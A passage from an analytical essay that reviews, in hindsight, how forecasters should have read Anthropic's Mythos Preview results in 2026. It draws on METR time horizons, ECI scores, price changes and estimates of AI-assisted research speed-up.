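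Those benchmarks mostly test whether a model can exploit a known flaw. There was weaker evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at finding new flaws. In May, reports of serious flaws from 21 large organisations rose to 262% above their 2025 average, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for the search. In the heavily audited curl software library, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

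### Marcus's objection

METR's graph caused alarm on social media. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus argued that people were reading far too much into it, because the tasks were all software development and a 50% success rate is a low bar when the main weakness of these systems is unreliability. He added that Mythos Preview was near the trend on the ECI, a broader measure. He predicted that it would complete fewer than 20%, and perhaps fewer than 10%, of the jobs on the Remote Labor Index, a test of paid online work.

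He was right that the 50% figure doesn't establish reliability. But requiring a higher success rate lowers the time horizon much more than it changes how fast the horizon grows. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon was about 12 hours and the 80% horizon about one hour, a gap of 3.6 doublings. If both horizons grow at the recent pace, the 80% horizon should reach any given task length a little over 14 months after the 50% horizon does. AISI calculated from METR's data that 80% horizons had been doubling every 4.2 months without Mythos Preview, and every 4 months with it.

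The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons may also be smaller than it looks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that most reasonable changes to the calculation lower the 50% horizons of recent models and often raise the 80% ones. This supports Marcus's distrust of the headline number but weakens his argument that stricter measures would look much less impressive. Nobody had published horizons at 95% or 99%, which he also asked for, so his doubts about those levels stand.

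Todd's point about the ECI needs qualifying. As a reader of his post noted, the ECI figure for Mythos Preview was a conversion of Anthropic's own scores, so it wasn't a second, broader test of the model. The conversion added a comparison with OpenAI and Google, which suggested that Anthropic had been behind them.

### The readings in hindsight

The claim of eight months of progress in two was exaggerated but not absurd as a measurement of one model against Anthropic's earlier trend line, but it failed as a forecast of the pace to come. The table starts from a score of 161 on 7 April and assumes an old pace of 14 points a year.

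| Pace after 7 April | Predicted ECI record on 3 September |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 166.7 |
| 1.86 times as fast | 171.6 |
| 4.3 times as fast | 185.6 |

GPT-6 Astra set the record that day with a score of 167. Todd had proposed watching whether the next big releases were also above the ECI trend. Some were above it and some below, all within about two points. In November Claude Fable 5.2 only tied with GPT-6.2 Astra, so Anthropic hadn't pulled ahead of its main rival on public models either.

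In spring, Todd considered it plausible that Mythos Preview's score was a fluke, since one noisy data point should barely move a trend. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, seemed to support him because it was only about one point above the old AECI line. But Opus 4.7 belonged to a smaller class of model, so it was a poor test of whether Mythos Preview's score had been luck. Fable 5 and the unreleased models that METR later examined kept the gain and added to it, which a lucky score can't explain.

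Evidence that Anthropic was catching up with competitors was available on launch day. In Anthropic's launch figures, Mythos Preview scored 97.6% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, 55 points above Opus 4.6's 42.3%, but OpenAI's older GPT-5.4 scored 95.2%. Most of that gain took Anthropic to where a competitor already was. According to Infobae, METR's November report on Anthropic also said that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low, which would make any return to normal look like acceleration. Catching up explains the public ECI scores well, but not the cyber results, where Anthropic was ahead of everyone.

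**A one-off increase in size.** The price was five times higher, which suggested a much larger model. A participant in the forum discussion argued that such an increase in size and pretraining compute should put the model ahead of the trend. If so, Anthropic had made several months of progress early and couldn't repeat the step soon.

Later prices make this harder to judge. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* lists the June successors at $10 and $50 per million tokens, and its *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists $8 and $40. The price of this class of model fell 68% within seven months, while the models improved. Anthropic may have made the successors smaller or more efficient, or may have set the first price high because it was short of chips. The April price was therefore weak evidence of size, and even weaker evidence that such abilities would stay expensive. A larger model may still have caused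 part of the jump, though METR's evidence suggests that faster growth in compute doesn't explain the wider acceleration.

**Real acceleration.** METR's November ratio for Anthropic was 1.9, almost the same as the 1.86 at the bottom of Anthropic's range in April. The lowest of the three ratios on the original chart was therefore the closest to the later result, and it also depended least on Mythos Preview alone.

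In April Anthropic said that AI had not caused the speed-up. Staff had confirmed in interviews that people made the main advances without much help from the earlier models. When the company checked several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a large research contribution, it found that the contributions were smaller than claimed. Anthropic also pointed out that a model's score reflects the work that went into building it, so any help Mythos Preview gave to researchers would appear only in its successors' scores.

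This is compatible with METR's later guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. Staff told Anthropic in April that the model made them about four times as productive, and the company estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times that gain. If progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, then

40^e = 2, so e = 0.19

A fourfold gain then speeds up progress by a factor of 4^0.19, or 1.3. The twelvefold gain that staff reported in October gives 1.6, close to the 1.7 implied by METR's two estimates together (1 plus 80% of 0.9). This is only a rough check because both productivity figures come from informal surveys. Still, the calculation shows how AI could have contributed little to Mythos Preview and much more to the models that followed.

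### The update for May 2026

By mid-May a forecaster had Anthropic's chart, AISI's two reports, METR's lower bound and GPT-5.5 as evidence, and could reasonably draw a different conclusion from it for each of three forecasts.

The release justified almost no change in estimates of the industry's general pace. The ECI record had risen about six points in four months, while the steady trend predicted five and a doubled pace would have produced ten.

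A forecaster would have been justified in somewhat raising the probability that Anthropic itself was now moving twice as fast. Suppose that probability started at 20%. By the previous section's formula, a gain of eight AECI points in two months raises it to about 45% if scores typically scatter by 3 points, but only to 25% if they scatter by 6. Anthropic's wide error bars and its control over the benchmarks favour the lower half of that range, so about a third would have been a fair estimate. If Anthropic's pace alone determined the arrival date in that section's example, this increase would move the average date about three months earlier.

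Forecasts of cyber capability deserved the largest change, because AISI had tested the models itself and models from two companies had exceeded its trend within weeks of each other. Moving those forecasts several months earlier was easy to defend in May, and Epoch's estimate of seven months supported the change in June.

In hindsight, the figure of a third for Anthropic looks too low, though most of the data that would have justified a higher one came from models that didn't exist yet. Dismissing the result as a fluke was a bigger mistake in the same direction. Forecasters who assumed that the whole field would progress three or four times as fast were much further off, and they could have seen that they were wrong by the end of April, when GPT-5.5 Pro scored 162.
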